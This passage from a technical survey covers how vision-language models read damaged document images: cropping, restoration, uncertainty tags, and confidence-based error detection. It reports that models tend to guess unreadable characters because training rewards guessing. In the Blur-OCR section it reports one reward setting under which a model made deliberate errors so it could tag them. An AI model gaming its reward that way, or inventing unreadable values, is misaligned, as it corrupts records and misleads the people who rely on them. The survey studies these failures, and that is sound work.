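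Whether to crop every time depends on the model. In cases where a model answered wrongly from the whole photograph but correctly from tiles, the two Gemini models had been highly confident in 43% to 48% of their wrong answers, compared with 5% to 9% for the two Claude models. With Claude, tiling only after an unsure reply came within 1.4 percentage points of tiling every photograph. Vohra and Xu recommend always using the two-step zoom with Gemini.

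A crop of a document should include the row label and column heading, so that the model doesn't return a correct number from the wrong line. Sending the crop in a new request, without the first reading, is also better because a model with "€1,430.00" in its context is more likely to write it again. *ZoomGain* (2026), which compares answers from whole images and crops, uses a prompt that tells the model not to infer unclear characters and to write "unknown" instead.

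### Why enlarging can't settle a 3 or an 8

Suppose the only surviving image of an invoice contains a digit that is 9 pixels high, and the grey smear on its left side fits a 3 and an 8 equally well. Ordinary enlargement, such as the bicubic method in most image editors, calculates each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. Enlarging the image four times makes the digit 36 pixels high, but the smear also becomes four times as wide and still fits both digits.

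Because the software computes the enlarged image entirely from the small one, the enlarged image adds no evidence about the paper:

P(8 | small image, enlarged image) = P(8 | small image)

The same equation applies to a neural network that redraws the digit. The network has learned what print usually looks like, but it has no further information about this invoice. If it draws a sharp 8, the chance that the paper has an 8 is still one in two. The next reader may report high confidence, though, because the smear that indicated the doubt is gone. A new photograph, by contrast, could favour one digit by 100 to 1.

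Shrinking an enlarged image and comparing it with the input discourages detail that contradicts the input, but it can still miss a wrong character, because a clean 3 and a clean 8 can shrink to nearly the same smear. Zyrek, Tarasiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven real-world super-resolution of document scans*, included this comparison when training networks to enlarge scans fourfold.

Enlarging an image can still help a model read it, but only if the detail survives in the file. A 9-pixel digit covers a small part of one visual token in Qwen3-VL, and at three times the size it nearly fills one. *Hawkeye* enlarges every image threefold before its model reads it, but doesn't report how much this step contributes. In Vohra and Xu's test, tiles improved accuracy by 5 to 12 points even on photographs that Claude had received at full size.

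### Straightening and contrast

Straightening a page also only rearranges pixels, but it follows a fixed formula. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) describes a search agent with a typical straightening tool, which looks for the largest four-sided outline in the photograph and maps its corners to a rectangle. If the tool finds no reliable outline, it returns the original image with a warning.

Contrast adjustment is similarly predictable. If the strokes on a worn receipt have a brightness of 185 and the paper 200, a tenfold stretch increases the difference from 15 levels to 150. This makes the strokes easier to see, but it amplifies any noise by the same factor, so the image is no stronger as evidence of what the text says. Converting the image to pure black and white is riskier, because a faint stroke lighter than the threshold disappears.

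### Learned restoration

Programs that correct lighting with neural networks can badly damage text. *DocPristine* (2026) compares several restorers on 120 photographs of pages with mixed damage, using the same document model, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, to read every version. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely the pixels match a clean reference, and higher is better.

| Restorer | PSNR | Text error | Overall reading score |
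|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 23.3% | 78.6 |
| DocProj | 8.2 | 44.2% | 50.2 |
| UDoc-GAN | 12.2 | 28.0% | 62.3 |
| DocTr | 15.3 | 17.4% | 77.7 |
| DocRes | 18.4 | 14.3% | 82.6 |
| DocPristine | 21.9 | 14.1% | 83.7 |
| People using photo software | – | 11.5% | 86.9 |

UDoc-GAN made the pages look more like the clean references but lowered the reading score by 16 points. The best restorers cut text errors by well over a third, so learned restoration can be worth trying. But the test leaves out pages whose text the experts damaged while cleaning them, so it over-represents pages that can be restored. It also doesn't count wrong digits separately.

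PSNR is especially poor at detecting a wrong digit. It is calculated as

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared pixel error)

Suppose a restorer reproduces a 6-megapixel page perfectly except for 40 pixels that it changes from black to white, turning an 8 into a 3. The PSNR is about 52, far above any score in the table. As *GLYPH-SR* (2025) points out, text often covers less than 1% of a photograph, so wrong characters barely affect measures like PSNR. Yet *Single Image Super-Resolution via Semantic Prompt and Cross-Modal Training on Content Area* (2026) highlights PSNR and a similar measure, SSIM, in its results on document images.

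Zyrek and colleagues measured how well software could locate text in the enlarged scans, which is closer to measuring reading. Several of their networks did better than bicubic enlargement. But the networks sometimes invented serifs or fragments of letters, which could raise the score while changing what the text said.

In *TGSR*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) enlarged 847 real low-resolution photographs of scenes containing text, then ran a text reader on them to find and read the words. The table converts their precision and recall into counts per 100 words actually in the photographs.

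| Method | Words read correctly | Wrong or extra words |
|---|---|---|
| Bicubic enlargement | 22 | 10 |
| Real-ESRGAN | 30 | 21 |
| PASD | 40 | 27 |
| SUPIR | 37 | 45 |
| TeReDiff | 42 | 37 |
| TeReDiff with TGSR | 42 | 17 |

SUPIR, which redraws the picture with an image generator, produced 15 more correct words than bicubic enlargement but also 35 more wrong ones. That might be acceptable for searching a photo collection, but not for reading a reference number.

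TGSR reduces the errors by leaving doubtful text blurred. During generation, a detector flags text that is likely to come out wrong and steers those areas towards a non-generative enlargement. On the smallest quarter of the text, this raised the share of correct words from 15% to 37%.

*OpenSearch-VL* describes an agent that can enlarge an image fourfold with a neural network before OCR, and says that "synthesizing high-frequency details" makes the reading more reliable. Synthesised detail may help a weak model read ordinary words, but it is not evidence of which digit the original image showed.

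### DocIntent

*DocIntent* describes a system that restores a photograph only when the user's question requires it. One multimodal model makes all the decisions, without extra training:

1. The model locates the part of the page that contains the answer. If it can read that part, it answers immediately, even if the rest of the page is damaged.
2. Otherwise, it identifies the damage that most hinders reading and chooses a tool. The tools remove blur, flatten the page, remove shadows, improve the general appearance, remove moiré or rotate the page.
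3. The model compares the images before and after. If the relevant text is harder to read, the software goes back to the earlier image and removes that tool from the list.
4. The process repeats until the model can answer, no suitable tool remains or ten rounds have passed.

The researchers tested eight models on WildDoc, where consistency requires a correct answer on all four photographs of a page.

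| Model | Score without restoration | Score with DocIntent | Consistency without restoration | Consistency with DocIntent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 84.3 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 76.5 | 78.4 | 63.5 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 76.1 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.0 | 75.1 | 55.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.5 | 71.6 | 49.7 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.9 | 69.5 | 38.7 | 47.7 |
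| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.5 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o | 51.6 | 57.9 | 31.9 | 43.7 |

Every model improved, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 with restoration still scored far below Gemini without it. Using a stronger model may therefore help more than restoring the image. DocIntent also used two to eight times as many tokens as answering directly.

Applying all five image-repair tools to every photograph in random order lowered Gemini's score from 83.0 to 79.0 and Qwen3.5-9B's from 68.5 to 63.2. Having the models list all the damage and repair it, whether or not it affected the answer, made little difference. When people who knew the question chose the tools by hand, Gemini scored 84.5 and Qwen 72.2, only slightly better than with DocIntent.

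Undoing bad repairs accounted for 2.4 points of Qwen's 3.1-point gain and about half of Gemini's 1.3-point gain. On clean scans, where there was little to repair, DocIntent lowered Qwen's score by 0.6 points and Gemini's by 0.2.

The comparison step can't catch every false stroke, because the model is prompted to judge only whether the needed text is clearer and can't check it against the original page. If a tool turned a smudged 3 into a sharp 8, the model would probably accept the change. The model can also misjudge whether an image needs restoring. GPT-5.2 averaged only 76.8 on photographs it judged readable without help, though this was much better than its 47.5 on the others.

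DocIntent also lacks the safer remedies of cropping from the original photograph and asking for a new one. The researchers reduced every photograph to at most 2,048 pixels on its longer side, so simply cropping the original might have achieved some of the gain from restoration. Because WildDoc leaves out unreadable pictures, the results don't show that restoration can recover text that a person can't read.

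### When to stop and ask for a new image

DocIntent always ends with an answer, even if no tool has helped. Its instructions for charts tell the model that failed restoration doesn't mean it is unable to answer. That makes sense in a test where a blank earns nothing, but a wrong payment is worse than a blank. For amounts, names and reference numbers, a stricter rule is safer:

- Ask for a new image immediately if glare has turned a character white, something covers it or the edge of the photograph cuts it off.
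- Otherwise, crop the field from the largest available file and read it. If it is still unclear, straighten it, adjust the contrast and read it once more.
- Try at most one learned restorer, and keep the unrestored crop beside the result. Accept a character only if its strokes are also visible in the unrestored crop.
- Stop and ask for a new image if the two versions give different readings, or if a character in the unrestored crop could still be either of two digits.

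A retake is often worth requesting even if the model is probably right. If a retake takes one minute and sorting out a wrong amount takes an hour, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a misreading is above 1 in 60, provided the new photograph is readable. If the paper no longer exists and there is no better copy, the model should leave a gap for any character it cannot read reliably.

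## Getting a model to mark what it cannot read

If nobody can supply a better image, a model can help by marking the characters it is unsure of. A clerk who sees "€1,4▯0.00" knows to ask the supplier, whereas a guess of "€1,430.00" may go straight into the next payment run. Models seldom mark unreadable characters unless asked, largely because the usual scoring and training methods reward guessing at least as much as leaving a gap.

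### Why models guess by default

Suppose a crease has removed one digit of a total. The character error rate (CER) counts one edit if the model leaves a gap or writes the wrong digit, and none if it writes the right one. A blind guess is right about one time in ten, so guessing lowers the average error and can never raise it. Exact match gives the same incentive, since a gap and a wrong amount both score 0.

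Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs* that the later stages of training encourage models to guess when unsure because they emphasise accuracy. Ordinary transcription training can teach the same habit. If developers blur a training page but keep its full text as the correct answer, the model learns to write characters it can't see.

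Penalising wrong characters changes the best strategy. If a right character earns 1 point, a gap earns 0 and a wrong character loses k points, guessing pays only when the chance p of being right is high enough:

p > k / (1 + k)

If wrong characters carry no penalty, the model can only gain by guessing. With a penalty of k = 1, a guess between two equally likely digits gains nothing on average, and with k = 9 the model should be more than 90% sure before it writes a character.

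### Gaps, tagged guesses and candidate readings

A model can mark an uncertain reading in several ways. In these examples, the digit could be an 8 or a 3, and curly brackets mark an uncertain reading.

| Output rule | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a gap | €1,4▯0.00 | Discards the evidence that the digit is an 8 or a 3 |
| Guess and tag the guess | €1,4{8}0.00 | A hurried reader may accept the guess |
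| Give candidate readings | €1,4{8/3}0.00 | Takes longer to check, and the true digit may not be among them |

Marking a gap makes sense when a digit is completely lost, because listing all ten possibilities would not help the clerk. Listing candidates is more useful when the image rules out most digits, since the clerk can then compare, for example, two possible totals with the order.

Markers can also give some information about the gap. *ATHAAR* (2026), a collection of medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, gives its human transcribers one marker for unreadable text within a line and another for a whole unreadable line. For a doubtful number, they insert a tag that names the numeral system, so a specialist knows what kind of number is missing.

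*Beyond Recognition* (2026) describes a system for Arabic manuscripts that keeps the recogniser's first reading unchanged and lists alternatives beside it. A language model can suggest a reading from context, but the system labels the suggestion as advice, and a researcher accepts, edits or rejects each reading.

Tags are safe only if the next program can parse them. Accounting software that strips everything except digits and the decimal point would turn "€1,4{8}0.00" into 1480.00, removing the mark that shows the 8 is uncertain. It would turn "€1,4{8/3}0.00" into 14830.00, about ten times the likely amount. The software should stop when it finds a bracket or a gap.

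### KIE-HVQA

KIE-HVQA, a test of damaged documents by He and colleagues, has 400 items. They include questions from OCRBench, receipts from the WildReceipt collection, and synthetic identity cards and documents with fictional details. The researchers damaged characters in the answers and labelled each character clear, partly hidden or lost. To check the labels, they showed cropped characters to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and people settled any disagreements. If both models made the same mistake on a label, no person would have reviewed it.

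They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. It first learned from examples that reason about each character and mark the damage. The second stage used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

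The reward is a weighted sum of three similarity scores, one each for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final answer. Each score compares the model's string with the correct one, using the same edit-based similarity as ANLS but with no cut-off.

In "Beautiful", the example with a partly covered "e" and no trace of "ti", the clear string is "Bauful", the unclear string is "e" and the final answer is "Beau", a gap and "ful". A model that writes "Beautiful" and treats all nine letters as clear does badly, even though it has the right word:

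| Reply | Clear | Unclear | Final answer | Average, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the "e" and leaves the gap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Writes "Beautiful" with no marks | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.48 |

Training raised the scores far above those of much larger models. These are the published results, averaged over the test:

| Model | Clear | Unclear | Final answer | Average |
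|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B model, both stages | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |
| Trained 7B model, first stage only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77 | 33.73 | 26.17 | 26.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 20.02 | 24.19 | 20.37 | 21.53 |
| InternVL3-78B | 6.09 | 8.59 | 6.43 | 7.04 |

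He and colleagues present the lead of about 28 points over GPT-4o as an improvement in "hallucination-free accuracy".

### How much of the score measures format

Poor reading doesn't easily explain GPT-4o's score of 22.78 on clear characters, because anyone can read them. The same model got 163 out of 200 on the ordinary OCRBench questions about key information. Poor reading is an even less plausible explanation for InternVL3-78B's score of 6.09.

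More likely, the untrained models didn't sort their characters into the expected classes. He and colleagues give an example in which a 2 in "224mg" is partly covered. GPT-4o correctly answered "224mg", but they count this as a failure because it didn't mark the damage. The trained model had practised this format in both stages, and the first stage alone accounts for 22 of the 28 points.

The scoring rule may also explain why GPT-4o did better on unclear characters than on clear ones. If an item has no unclear characters and the model lists none, the published formula gives a full score for that part, so a model that never marks anything as unclear would get full scores on every such item.

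Some of the published numbers are doubtful too. The rows for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and a model listed as "Qwen2.5-VL-8B" are identical in every column. The second is probably the 7-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues started from, so we can't tell from the table how much their training improved it. InternVL3's 8B and 78B versions also have identical scores on cards. Gemini's final-answer score on cards is 26.77, the same as Claude 3.7's and about 20 points below Gemini's other two scores on cards.

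The published averages are consistent with a weight of about 60% on WildReceipt, a collection that also supplied some of the reinforcement learning data. The test therefore gives most weight to a kind of document the model was trained on.

Two of the results are more convincing. The trained model answered 183 of the 200 key-information questions correctly and the original answered 182, so training did not harm ordinary reading. The choice of reward also plainly mattered. When the second stage rewarded only clear characters, the score on unclear ones fell from 57.25 to 44.15, which supports the idea that models learn to ignore damage when they get no reward for marking it.

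A fairer comparison would give every model the same worked examples of the tags, then count how often each one wrote a character where the image showed none. KIE-HVQA hides characters but never changes them, as Lee and colleagues point out, so even a low count wouldn't show whether a model would correct an odd but legible spelling.

### Blur-OCR and uncertainty tags

In *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, Guan and colleagues let the model guess but require it to tag words it may have misread. Their test, Blur-OCR, uses images of text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, artificially degraded with noise, blur, low resolution, background textures and covered patches. According to a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes, Blur-OCR has 107,520 training images and 2,048 test images.

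This rule differs from He's in what counts as doubtful. If a model correctly restores the hidden "ti" in "Beautiful", He's rule still requires a gap, but Guan's doesn't require a tag, because the word is right. Guan's rule gives a cleaner text for ordinary prose, but He's is safer for a name in an archive, because the historian needs to know which letters are on the paper.

To make training examples, the researchers had the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B transcribe damaged pages, compared the results with the true text, and put tags around the model's mistakes. Without this first step, the model learned almost nothing about tagging from reinforcement learning, and its tag F1 score was 0.009.

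The second stage again used GRPO. If e is the share of the text that is wrong, the reward is

reward = (1 − e) + 0.9 × η × e × F

F measures how well the tags match the errors, from 0 to 1, and gives more weight to avoiding false tags than to finding every error. η is normally 1. The table applies the formula to a page of 100 words:

| Behaviour | Words misread | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tags nothing | 10 | 0.900 |
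| Tags every word | 10 | 0.911 |
| Tags exactly the misread words | 10 | 0.990 |
| Misreads ten more words on purpose and tags all 20 | 20 | 0.980 |

Tagging everything or nothing earns little, because only accurate tags recover most of the points lost to errors. The factor of 0.9 discourages deliberate mistakes. If it were 1, the last two rows would both earn 1.000. When the researchers tried that value, the tag F1 score rose to 0.811, but word accuracy fell to 0.767 because the model had started making errors so that it could tag them. A tag score is therefore hard to interpret without the word accuracy.

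An extra error can raise the reward for a model whose tags are poor, although the summary says it always lowers it. A model that finds none of its ten errors gets a reward of 0.90, but it would get 0.95 if it misread ten more words and tagged only those. The first training stage probably helps by giving the model reasonable tags to start with. In practice, the final model's word accuracy was 0.839, almost the same as the 0.840 listed for the untrained model.

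The model could also get undeserved credit by skipping text. Missing words next to a tag count as flagged, so one tag could cover a whole missing paragraph. If the transcription's length differs too much from the true text's, η drops to one half, which halves the credit for tags. Without this term, word accuracy fell to 0.782.

### What a tag F1 of 0.685 means on a page

The final model's F1 score for tagged words was 0.685. F1 combines precision, the share of tagged words that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong words that have a tag:

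F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The summary gives a recall of 0.620, so precision must be about 0.765. On a page with 20 misread words, the model would behave roughly like this:

| | Misread words | Correct words |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 12 | 4 |
| Not tagged | 8 | 100 |

A person who checked the 16 tagged words would find 12 of the 20 errors with little work, but would miss the other eight. At the model's measured accuracy, a page with 20 errors has only about 124 words, so these pages are badly damaged. About 7% of the untagged words are still wrong, so the lack of a tag isn't enough reason to pay an amount shown on the page.

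On cleaner documents, most of the model's tags could be false alarms. Suppose a company uses the model to read 3,000 invoice fields, the model misreads 60, and it tags errors and correct words at the same rates as on Blur-OCR. It would tag 37 of the wrong fields and about 108 of the correct ones, so only about one tag in four would mark an error. Sharper images should produce fewer false tags, but the company would have to measure this.

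In the same comparison, the tag F1 was 0.04 for GPT-4o, 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.21 for Claude Opus 4. These models had no training on the tags, so the comparison has the same weakness as KIE-HVQA's. Estimating uncertainty directly from the word probabilities of the Qwen model, also without training on the tags, gave an F1 of 0.41.

### Labels that context can and can't restore

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, August 2026) tested models without requiring any special format. It used charts from scientific papers, each with one piece of text blurred until it was unreadable. The rest of the chart gave enough information to work out the missing text in 215 images, for example because the blurred number was part of a regular series on an axis, but not in another 228.

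They then asked a question whose answer depended on the blurred text, without mentioning the damage. A GPT-4o judge recorded whether each reply expressed doubt, whether it gave a specific answer, and whether that answer was correct.

| Model | Admitted doubt, text not recoverable | Share of stated answers that were right, text recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 59% |
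| Llama 4 Maverick | 19% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7% | 22% |

GPT-5.2 stated an answer for 96% of the unrecoverable labels. It abstained on at most 4% of them under the rule in *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems*, which doesn't count a caveat followed by an answer as an abstention. Across all eight models, only 5% to 14% of answers about unrecoverable labels were right.

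Models that read charts well didn't always admit what they couldn't read. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described undamaged charts almost equally well, scoring 91.6 and 90.2 out of 100. When asked for information that a chart never contained, such as a sample size, GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 out of 1 for refusing to invent it. It seems to have treated blurred labels differently from missing information.

Oamen and colleagues suspect that direct questions push models towards an answer. GPT-5.2 expressed doubt in 23% of its descriptions of the chart, compared with 8% of its answers to questions about the label. Gemini's results went the other way, with 59% for descriptions and 71% for questions, so the effect isn't general. One of the paper's figure captions gives Gemini's rate for questions as 90%, but the abstract, main text and results table all give 71%.

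Context was enough to work out each of the recoverable labels, yet about a third of Gemini's stated answers and about two in five of GPT-5.2's were wrong. Even a reasonable inference should therefore at least be tagged in a transcription, so that nobody mistakes it for text the model read from the image.

### What an instruction can achieve

Asking a model to mark unreadable text is easy, but there is little evidence on how well it works. Most of the models shown in the Uruguayan archive study wrote words for one unreadable patch despite an instruction to mark illegible text. Oamen and colleagues gave no such instruction, so their results show only the default behaviour. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* found that newer, larger models handle ambiguous images better but often hallucinate because they follow instructions too strictly. A prompt that requires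 an answer may therefore lead a model to invent one.

A reasonable instruction for transcription is:

> Copy the text in this image exactly as printed. Keep spelling mistakes, unusual names and sums that don't add up. If part of a character is missing or blurred but one reading fits best, put that reading in curly brackets, as in €1,4{8}0.00. If two or three readings fit about equally well, give them all, as in €1,4{8/3}0.00. If you can't see a character at all, write ▯. Don't work it out from the rest of the word, other numbers on the page or what you know. If a whole line is unreadable, write {unreadable line}. Don't mark characters that are clear. Gaps are acceptable, and a wrong character is worse than a gap.

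The first paragraph is meant to keep the model from rewriting the text, and the warning about other numbers is meant to keep it from changing figures to make sums add up. The last paragraph states the penalty that ordinary scoring leaves out and discourages the model from marking everything as unreadable.

For field extraction, the output format also has to allow a missing value. If the software requires a number for "total", the model has to supply one even when it can't read the figure. A better format stores the total as text, with a second field for its status (clear, doubtful or unreadable) and a third for other possible readings.

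A company can test the instruction by running the same images with and without it, and counting the results separately for readable and unreadable fields. Suppose the model fills in 90% of unreadable fields without the instruction and 40% with it, and every guess is wrong. Suppose also that the instruction raises the share of readable fields the model flags from 1% to 6%. If 10 of every 1,000 fields are unreadable, the instruction replaces five silent errors with justified flags but adds about 50 needless ones.

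If a clerk spends one minute on each flag and 60 minutes on each wrong amount, the instruction saves about four hours per 1,000 amounts. For dates, where an error takes 10 minutes to correct, the instruction would add about five minutes more work than it saves.

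## Finding misreadings through probabilities, internal states and disagreement

An uncertainty tag helps only if the model writes one, but software can also look for signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the text. The model may have given 8 and 3 nearly equal probabilities, it may answer differently on a second run, or another model may read the digit differently. A detector uses such a signal to score each field, and a person reviews the fields with the worst scores.

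### The review arithmetic

Suppose a model extracts 10,000 fields and misreads 200. A detector catches 80% of the misread fields and raises false alarms on 5% of the correct ones:

| | Misread | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Passed | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |

Coverage, the share of fields that pass without review, is 93.5% here. Precision, the share of flagged fields that are wrong, is 160/650, or about 25%. The remaining error, the share of passed fields that are wrong, is 40/9,350, or 0.43%, compared with 2% of all fields. A clerk who checked fields at random would have to check 8,000 to find 160 errors.

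Most studies summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.96 to catch 80% of errors while wrongly flagging 5% of correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.7, it would catch fewer than one error in five at the same false-alarm rate.

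The signals differ in the access they need and what they cost:

| Signal | What it needs | Extra cost per document |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities from the model | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Any model that follows instructions | A few tokens |
| Probe on internal states | An open model and labelled errors | Very little after training |
| Repeated sampling | Any model | Several more readings |
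| Agreement between models | At least two readers | One reading per extra model |

### Token probability

An open model gives the probability of every token it writes, and some commercial services return these figures on request. A field usually has several tokens, so the software has to combine their probabilities. Suppose a model writes an eight-digit invoice number one digit at a time, with a probability of 0.55 for the sixth digit and 0.999 for each of the others. The geometric mean is 0.93 and the first digit's probability is 0.999, so both make the number look safe, and only the lowest value, 0.55, clearly shows that the sixth digit is uncertain.

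In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared these choices on land registers in Bangladesh, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained on such pages. The lowest token probability in a field or page had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97. On the index pages, which list record and plot numbers, the first token's probability had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.64, because a misread digit is often not the first one.

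*ConfBench*, a test of confidence scores introduced in *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026), covers 1,346 artificially degraded document variants. Munim and colleagues report that the first token's probability worked better on it as a confidence score than the average across tokens. The documents may explain the difference. If a model picks the wrong date from a page, the first token's probability may already be lower, but if it misreads a plot number, the error can occur at any digit.

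Results were much weaker in *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026), which tested GPT-4o on invoices. The model got about a quarter of the fields wrong. The last column below converts each AUROC under the same bell-curve assumption.

| Signal | AUROC | Errors caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | about 17% |
| Average token probability | 0.705 | about 19% |
| Five repeated samples | 0.744 | about 24% |
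| Classifier trained on token statistics | 0.880 | about 51% |
| Classifier trained on OCR signals | 0.896 | about 55% |
| Classifier trained on all 40 signals | 0.928 | about 66% |

Kumar argues that most extraction errors come from the document, and that a model can assign high probability to its transcription of unreadable text, so an OCR engine's confidence is a better signal than the model's token probabilities. The table supports this only weakly, because the classifier that used token statistics scored within 0.016 of the one that used OCR signals, and with 267 test fields that gap could easily be chance. The average token probability was a poor summary, and a classifier that also used the lowest probability, the spread and figures from a second reading did far better than the average alone.

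One of Kumar's main figures, 99.1% accuracy when the system passes 80% of fields, can't be right. Only 73.3% of all the fields were correct, so even if a perfect detector passed 80% of them, at most 92% of those fields could be correct.

Structured output can also distort the probabilities. Suppose the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 3 a probability of 0.1, but the software allows only digits. After rescaling, 8 appears to have a probability of 0.75. *Native Association* (2026) describes a system for reading players' shirt numbers that avoids this by running the finished answer through the model again without the restriction. This adds about 10% to the generation time.

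### Sliding-window entropy

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Commercial services usually return only the likeliest few, so Kaltchenko (2025), in *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, combines all the others into one "tail":

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ − p_tail log₂ p_tail

If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.50, 3 a probability of 0.45 and all other tokens a combined 0.05, the entropy is 1.23 bits. If it gives one token 0.99, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. Grouping the remaining tokens into one outcome can only lower the entropy, so the formula never overstates the model's uncertainty.

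Kaltchenko's method averages the entropy over every run of ten consecutive tokens and highlights the three runs with the highest averages. GPT-4o transcribed 12 mathematical pages at three resolutions, and three annotators marked the errors. Most errors fell in the highlighted passages, but some highlighted passages contained no errors. The study doesn't report precision or recall.

The window suits formulas, where a lost bracket tends to disturb the tokens around it, but it is less suitable for invoice numbers. One digit at 1.23 bits among nine tokens at 0.08 bits each averages about 0.2 bits, so ten mildly uncertain words at 0.3 bits each would rank above it. The highest single-token entropy is a safer score for critical fields. The rule of three highlights passages even on a perfect page and can't cover all the errors on a very bad one.

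### Why a wrong name can have a high probability

In the earlier example of the blurred "Smyth", a prior of 50 to 1 for "Smith" gave the wrong name a probability of 93%. A prior of 1,000 to 1 would raise that to 99.6%, enough to pass a 99% threshold.

That figure may be right on average, but it is just as high for the few people who are really named Smyth, so no threshold can separate them from the others. The prior for a digit is usually flat, so blur that makes an 8 look like a 3 also lowers the probability of whichever digit the model writes. Token probability should therefore be more reliable for finding misread digits than for finding common names that have replaced rare ones.

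Repeated sampling has the same weakness. The software runs the model several times with some randomness and measures how often the answers agree, to roughly estimate probabilities that a service doesn't provide. If the model has a 93% chance of answering "Smith" each time, all five samples would agree on that wrong name about 68% of the time. Kumar points out that five samples also give only six possible levels of agreement with the original answer, so they rank fields coarsely.

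### Stated confidence

A user can ask any model how confident it is, but the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested three older models, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, with questions about photographs with increasing noise, blur or JPEG compression. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision correctly answered that it had an ear tag, with 95% confidence. On a noisier copy, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

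They measured the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m. If a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and 80 are right, the error is 15 percentage points. The error rose with damage for all three models, because accuracy fell while confidence changed much less. On easy questions the rise was very small for blur and JPEG compression, but on hard ones it was clear for every kind of damage. The test used fewer than 80 photographs and no documents.

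Confidence scores can have a low calibration error without being useful for detecting misreadings. A model that is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found almost this behaviour in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model identifying food in degraded photographs. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Its token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.9 in most conditions, but each condition had only 100 photographs and accuracy was mostly above 90%, so many of those figures are based on a handful of errors, and the "clean" result is based on one.

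Severe darkness caused far more errors, and neither token probability nor stated confidence identified them well. Accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, while average token probability fell by only 0.06. The AUROC was 0.62 for token probability and 0.68 for stated confidence. Checking for very dark images before the model reads them would be more dependable than either score.

Newer models may be better at stating confidence. On difficult text-only questions, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85 for the stated confidence of four models, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for ten repeated samples. These results may not carry over to reading, because judging whether one remembers a fact is different from judging whether a digit is blurred. Among document tasks, *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) recommends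 trusting confidence scores first for looking up values and last for free descriptions.

### Probes on internal states

A model's vectors may contain evidence of an error that its answer doesn't show. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from these vectors whether an answer is wrong. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, call their version Latent Representation Probing. It works in four steps:

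1. The model answers questions that have known answers, and a scoring program labels each reply by how correct it is.
2. At each layer, the software averages the vectors for the tokens in the reply.
3. A small network learns to predict correctness from each layer's average.
4. The five layers that do best on separate validation questions vote on each new reply.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B on four datasets: OCRBench v2, with 10,000 varied text-reading questions; SEED-Bench-2-Plus, with charts, maps and web pages; HierText, with text in scenes and documents; and EgoTextVQA, with outdoor video. Each dataset's questions were split into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The table shows how often each method either passed a correct answer or rejected a wrong one, averaged over the datasets.

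| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer "I don't know" if unsure | 42.7% | 50.4% |
| Stated confidence from 1 to 5 | 60.4% | 45.5% |
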